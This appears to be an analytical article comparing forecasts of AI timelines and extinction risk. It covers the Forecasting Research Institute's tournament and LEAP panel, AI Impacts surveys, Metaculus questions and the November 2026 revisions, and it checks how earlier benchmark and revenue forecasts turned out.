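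Both groups thought it likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the skeptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. This question also covered a halving of the population and very low human well-being. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about the speed of change. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also gave more weight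 to multi-step theoretical arguments.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be rational, since a trusted colleague's change of mind is evidence, but it means that an expert median depends on which communities the organizers recruit from. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The experts' 3% is therefore not an independent check on whether worried researchers inflate AI Impacts' results.

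### Comparing the risk figures with AI Impacts' 5%

The tournament's extinction question was narrower than AI Impacts' questions because it had a deadline of 2100 and did not count a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | 5% |
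| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 0.12% |

The deadline seems to matter little, since adding one did not change AI Impacts' median. Leaving out disempowerment probably matters more. Grace thinks literal extinction may be only a small part of what her respondents had in mind, while the superforecasters had to picture an AI killing almost everyone, including people in very remote places. An expert who gives 3% to that outcome could easily give more than 5% to AI Impacts' broader one. The tournament's AI experts may therefore have been more worried than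 AI Impacts' respondents, even though they gave a lower figure.

Answers from the survey after the tournament suggest that the thirteenfold gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and AI Impacts' 5% overstates the disagreement. Hadshar's companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*, reports that when the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts gave 6% and 7%.

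These answers are most comparable to those for AI Impacts' older question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which also assumes human-level AI, has no deadline and got a median of 5%. Superforecasters' estimates for outcomes by 2200, assuming AGI, are not very far from 5%, although the survey offered no incentives and the superforecasters gave inconsistent answers elsewhere in it. A good part of the thirteenfold gap seems to come from what each group was told to assume.

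### Percentages and odds

Karger et al. also tested members of the public, and the results cast some doubt on all of these small percentages. People who were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others had to answer in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

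The test changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. Asking for a percentage may push answers up, because people may think of percentages as numbers between 1 and 99. Or a list of freak accidents may push answers down, by suggesting that extinction is similarly unlikely. Either way, most people evidently had no firm number in mind.

An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much weaker effect could change the risk estimates greatly. If the format changed the experts' estimates by a factor of only one hundred, their 3% would become 0.03%.

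In her AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that the test doesn't explain away the researchers' 5%. Besides her point about rounding to 0 or 1, she argues that if 5% stands for something tiny, then perhaps 10% does too, and it becomes hard to say what 50% stands for. She adds that the effect is extreme, that as far as she knows only one study has found it, and that nobody has shown the odds format to be more reliable. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI also gave similar or slightly higher estimates, although more thought should have exposed the mistake.

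Grace's argument works well against the idea that people round up tiny numbers. It works less well against anchoring, because a percentage scale could raise even the high answers. Her point about people who had thought more about the subject is better evidence, though people who are already worried are also more likely to think about it. Randomly assigning AI researchers to one format or the other would be a much better test than arguing from the public's answers.

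### A panel that keeps forecasting

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a standing group roughly every month and is due to run for three years. At the time of its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

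The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. AI Impacts probably would not have invited the economists and policy experts, who made up more than half of the panel. Profession seems to have made little difference to the forecasts. When the institute compared the four groups' forecasts, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

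LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

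This target is easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI because it excludes physical work and the system can cost more than a person. It is harder in one respect, because the system must be for sale.

The institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median answer in both groups was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

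The 2050 date looks like AI Impacts' 2047, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Putting that back gives the following for the experts:

- by 2039, 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 80% × 75% = 60%

An even chance lies halfway between the last two, at around 2057. The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the date by which experts expect AGI and omits the condition, so readers could easily make the mistake. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives 40% by 2047, and their even-chance date must also be later than the published one.

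The 2057 date is only illustrative, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people, and multiplying them may not give the median of individual answers. Experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also name later years when told to assume it will. Still, LEAP's experts appear to expect an easier milestone about a decade later than AI Impacts' 2023 respondents expected HLMI, even though LEAP surveyed its experts more than two years later.

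Some of that delay may come from requiring a commercial product and a majority of panelists. The form of the question may matter too, since AI Impacts' fixed-years form also gave a date of about 2057 for HLMI.

The tournament's superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than its AI experts did, but in 2026 the conditional date for AGI from LEAP's superforecasters was three years earlier than the one from LEAP's experts. The definitions and the people both differed, so these results don't measure how much anyone's forecast changed.

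A cleaner comparison comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then did so again about nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half.

The institute has published at least two waves since then. Wave 9, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, returned to the tournament's subject and asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Wave 10, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth.

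### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The institute often asks LEAP panelists to predict what the panel itself will conclude, because it can score those predictions even when nobody can measure the outcome directly. In its first LEAP report, published in November 2025, the institute misreported the answers to one such question as probabilities. The question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid AI progress as the best description at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks.

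In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The forum writer titotal then worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025).

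Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The panelist's best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another panelist might be certain that progress will not be rapid, but expect 26% of colleagues to mistakenly choose "rapid". Both would answer 26%, so nobody could infer from that answer what either believes about AI.

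By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but some respondents probably misread it. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of predicted votes and ordinary probabilities.

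Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the problem affected one question and that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. The institute also defended asking about votes, arguing that a plain question about "rapid progress" might have no agreed answer in 2030. titotal agreed that questions need to be scorable, but recommended also asking panelists directly for their own probability.

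The 80% figure from 2026 does not contain the same error, because it is an estimate of the probability that more than half of the panel would agree AGI exists. That probability still depends on the panel's judgment, so someone who expects the panelists to be slow to recognize AGI should give a lower number than someone who trusts them to notice it.

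## Metaculus, and how the forecasts compare with events

Metaculus, a forecasting website started by physicist Anthony Aguirre and astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, lets anyone take part, whereas AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute choose whose forecasts to collect. Metaculus users expect "general AI" around 2030, well before the 2047 date for HLMI from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. But they are forecasting when a machine will pass a short list of tests, which is different from doing every job.

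### How Metaculus makes a forecast

Metaculus users answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, and a question about a date with a probability distribution over possible dates. The community prediction is the median of these forecasts, with recent ones given more weight. Users can revise their forecasts, so the community prediction changes in response to news, whereas each AI Impacts survey records opinions only once. Unlike a prediction market, Metaculus has no shares to buy or sell.

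Only administrators can settle a question. They mark it ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Otherwise each user gets a score. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the scoring gives users an incentive to enter what they really believe.

That incentive is probably weak for distant events. The site's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) can stay open until 2200, so users may wait a very long time to learn how accurate their forecasts were.

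Around 1,800 people have forecast on that question, and about 1,900 on the harder one about general AI. They chose to take part, so there is no response rate and no list of nonrespondents to compare them with. Metaculus names effective altruism among its main subjects, and Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The concern that AI Impacts' respondents may be unrepresentative therefore applies at least as much to Metaculus users. Unlike survey respondents, though, Metaculus users build up a public record of accuracy.

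### Two lists of tests

Both AI questions ask when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce a single system that can pass all the tests on a list.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test, of the kind required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to; a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics | An average of at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects |
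| Other skills | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play | Solving the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS; assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the wording of the harder list. In the list's Turing test, judges ask difficult questions to try to identify the machine, and one good demonstration of a machine passing is enough to meet the requirement.

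These are much narrower targets than HLMI. A machine could pass every test and still be unable to run a project for a month, and Longterm Wiki relays a similar warning that such a system might not be able to replace human workers. Metaculus also sets no limit on cost. But its criteria are stricter than AI Impacts' in two ways. A single system has to pass every test, whereas HLMI could presumably be a collection of specialized machines. Metaculus also requires someone to demonstrate the system, while AI Impacts asks only what is feasible, so a machine that could do any office job would not count as general AI on Metaculus until it, or a similar one, had built the model car.

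The community's median dates have changed as follows.

| Time of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | around 2050 | – |
| 2022 | – | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Around the start of 2025 | October 2026 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2023 dates come from The Decoder, a news site, which also reported that the median for general AI had come forward by about 25 years in a single year. AI Impacts' HLMI date also came forward between 2022 and 2023, but only by 13 years.

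Since then the Metaculus dates have hardly moved, although AI has improved enormously. The date for weakly general AI is now 20 months later. In 2023 the community forecast January 2026, but that month passed with the question still open, so on a literal reading the community was too optimistic about the speed of progress.

The criteria are probably part of the reason. The SAT test allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, so a model trained on much of the web would almost certainly fail it, however good the model is at mathematics. Companies also have little reason to work on a 1984 Atari game. A forecaster may think that AI is already generally capable and still expect a long wait before any system meets every criterion.

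The latest medians are also hard to reconcile. Metaculus users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and medians from different groups don't have to add up. Still, the mismatch suggests that many users focus more on each question's wording than on one consistent future. The ranges are also wide, with the middle half of the distribution for general AI running from March 2028 to October 2036.

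The Metaculus community forecast, based on 168 forecasters, gives a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. On a separate question about the human population at that point, the median forecast is 8.79 billion and the lower quartile is 8.4 billion, so the typical user doesn't expect a smaller catastrophe either.

Metaculus' 1% is lower than AI Impacts' 5%, but it covers only five years and leaves out permanent disempowerment. It matches the 1% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction by 2100 when they assumed AGI by 2070. The scoring also gives users who care about points a reason to answer close to zero whatever they believe, because they would be rewarded if humanity survived and would not be alive to be penalized if it didn't.

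### The revisions of November 2026

Some forecasters have recently moved to much earlier dates than Metaculus. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario of very rapid progress, published new forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, a company has reached this point when it would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

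They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That target is closer to HLMI, for which AI Impacts' 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027.

Most of the change came from one estimate by METR, the organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

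They then tried several ways of projecting the arrival date:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives February 2027.

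The agreement is less impressive than it looks because these methods rely heavily on evidence about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a figure near the lower end would considerably change the conclusions. The February date is also unreliable because it is based on a model that its makers have just found to be badly wrong. They acknowledge that the post was hasty and have not settled on why the model failed.

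*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI in the same direction that month, from 2031 to about 2028. Both groups are small and follow AI news closely, so their forecasts are better read as the views of particular forecasters than as a new expert consensus.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but some of the same groups made predictions about the next year or two. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check on the near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, or standard tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters made larger errors, which matters because their record was the main reason to trust their low estimates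 of AI risk.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, also underestimated progress in programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives its forecasts from November and December 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult coding problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

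The jump was smaller than it looks in percentages. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set in question had only 15 problems, so each one counted for almost seven percentage points. A score of 33% meant five correct answers, and 14% meant about two. The earlier leading models had solved one each, and three between them. The experts were still wrong by years.

METR's 80% time horizon is a more informative case. It is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with 80% success. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of that year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours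 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, more than nine-tenths of the experts' year-end figure. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

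A 50% date of 2054 leaves room for an early success, so this one result can't show that the researchers' whole distribution was wrong. It is also the most striking miss among many questions, so anyone looking for a bad forecast would pick it. But people with less reason to be cautious were also surprised. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027.

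Todd (2026) reports that estimate and the survey median in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of forecasts. Todd argues that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Events that the company heads predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

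Todd has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025, so his review partly assesses his own forecasts. He forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Even so, he had expected faster progress than most of the panel.

Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027" projected annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

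Todd gives two reasons for his errors, which could well apply to other people. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

The claim that almost everyone was too slow needs some qualification. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, so his uncertainty was more realistic than his central guesses. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. In 2023, the Metaculus community predicted that weakly general AI would arrive too early, at least by its own criteria.

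### Forecasts that were about right

The clearest counterexample is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the forecasts of 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. They answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

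| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; an expert reference solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
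| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The revenue forecast was far too low. (The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.)

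These respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. The survey therefore gives no evidence that people with short timelines understand AI better.

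OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's reported FrontierMath score of 24% was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. The accuracy of the 40% forecast therefore also depended heavily on respondents who had seen the news.

The survey also had yes-or-no questions, which allow a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. Their medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, so the score for the medians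 is

[(0.60 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)²] / 3 = (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

That is slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. But in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the CBRN question unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced the rating system the question referred to. Without that question, the score is about 0.14, which is respectable. There are so few questions that how one is resolved can change whether the forecasters appear accurate.

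Forecasters were also right that AI would have had little effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd expected most of the economy to continue much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

Nearly all the large misses are in the same direction, which is a reason to move dates for human-level AI somewhat earlier. It is a weaker reason than the number of misses suggests, because many of them could come from a single mistake. If progress sped up once, in 2024, and forecasters were slow to believe it, dozens of benchmark forecasts would be wrong together, and they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens.

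How much earlier depends on what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027" who then expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether high scores mean that AI is close to doing people's jobs. Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts for every benchmark in the table, and the 2025 results would not show which of them was right about AGI. If many respondents to the AI Digest survey disagreed in this way, that would explain why the early and late groups scored equally.

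The mathematics result has a similar limit. HLMI requires machines to match human workers, and no human had solved Navier–Stokes, so the 2054 forecast could have been badly wrong even if the HLMI date was about right. The result does show that abilities can arrive in an order researchers did not expect, and a machine that can solve a famous mathematics problem may still be unable to do something that an office worker or plumber does every day.

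The lack of much economic change so far is also only weak evidence for the later dates. People who expected AGI by 2030 and people who expected it after 2050 could both predict little change by 2026, so that outcome barely helps us choose between the dates. Ordinary growth and employment would be much stronger evidence for long timelines if they continued for several years after AI had passed most tests of office work.

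The scores are even less relevant to extinction risk, since every outcome in 2025 and 2026 would be compatible with a true risk this century of either 0.4% or 5%. Faster progress is a reason to raise a low estimate mainly when that estimate depends on slow progress. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, for example, expected most of the danger to come after 2100. If AI is developing much faster than they assumed, some of that later risk should move into this century. Someone who expects advanced AI to be safe whenever it arrives has no such reason to change their estimate.
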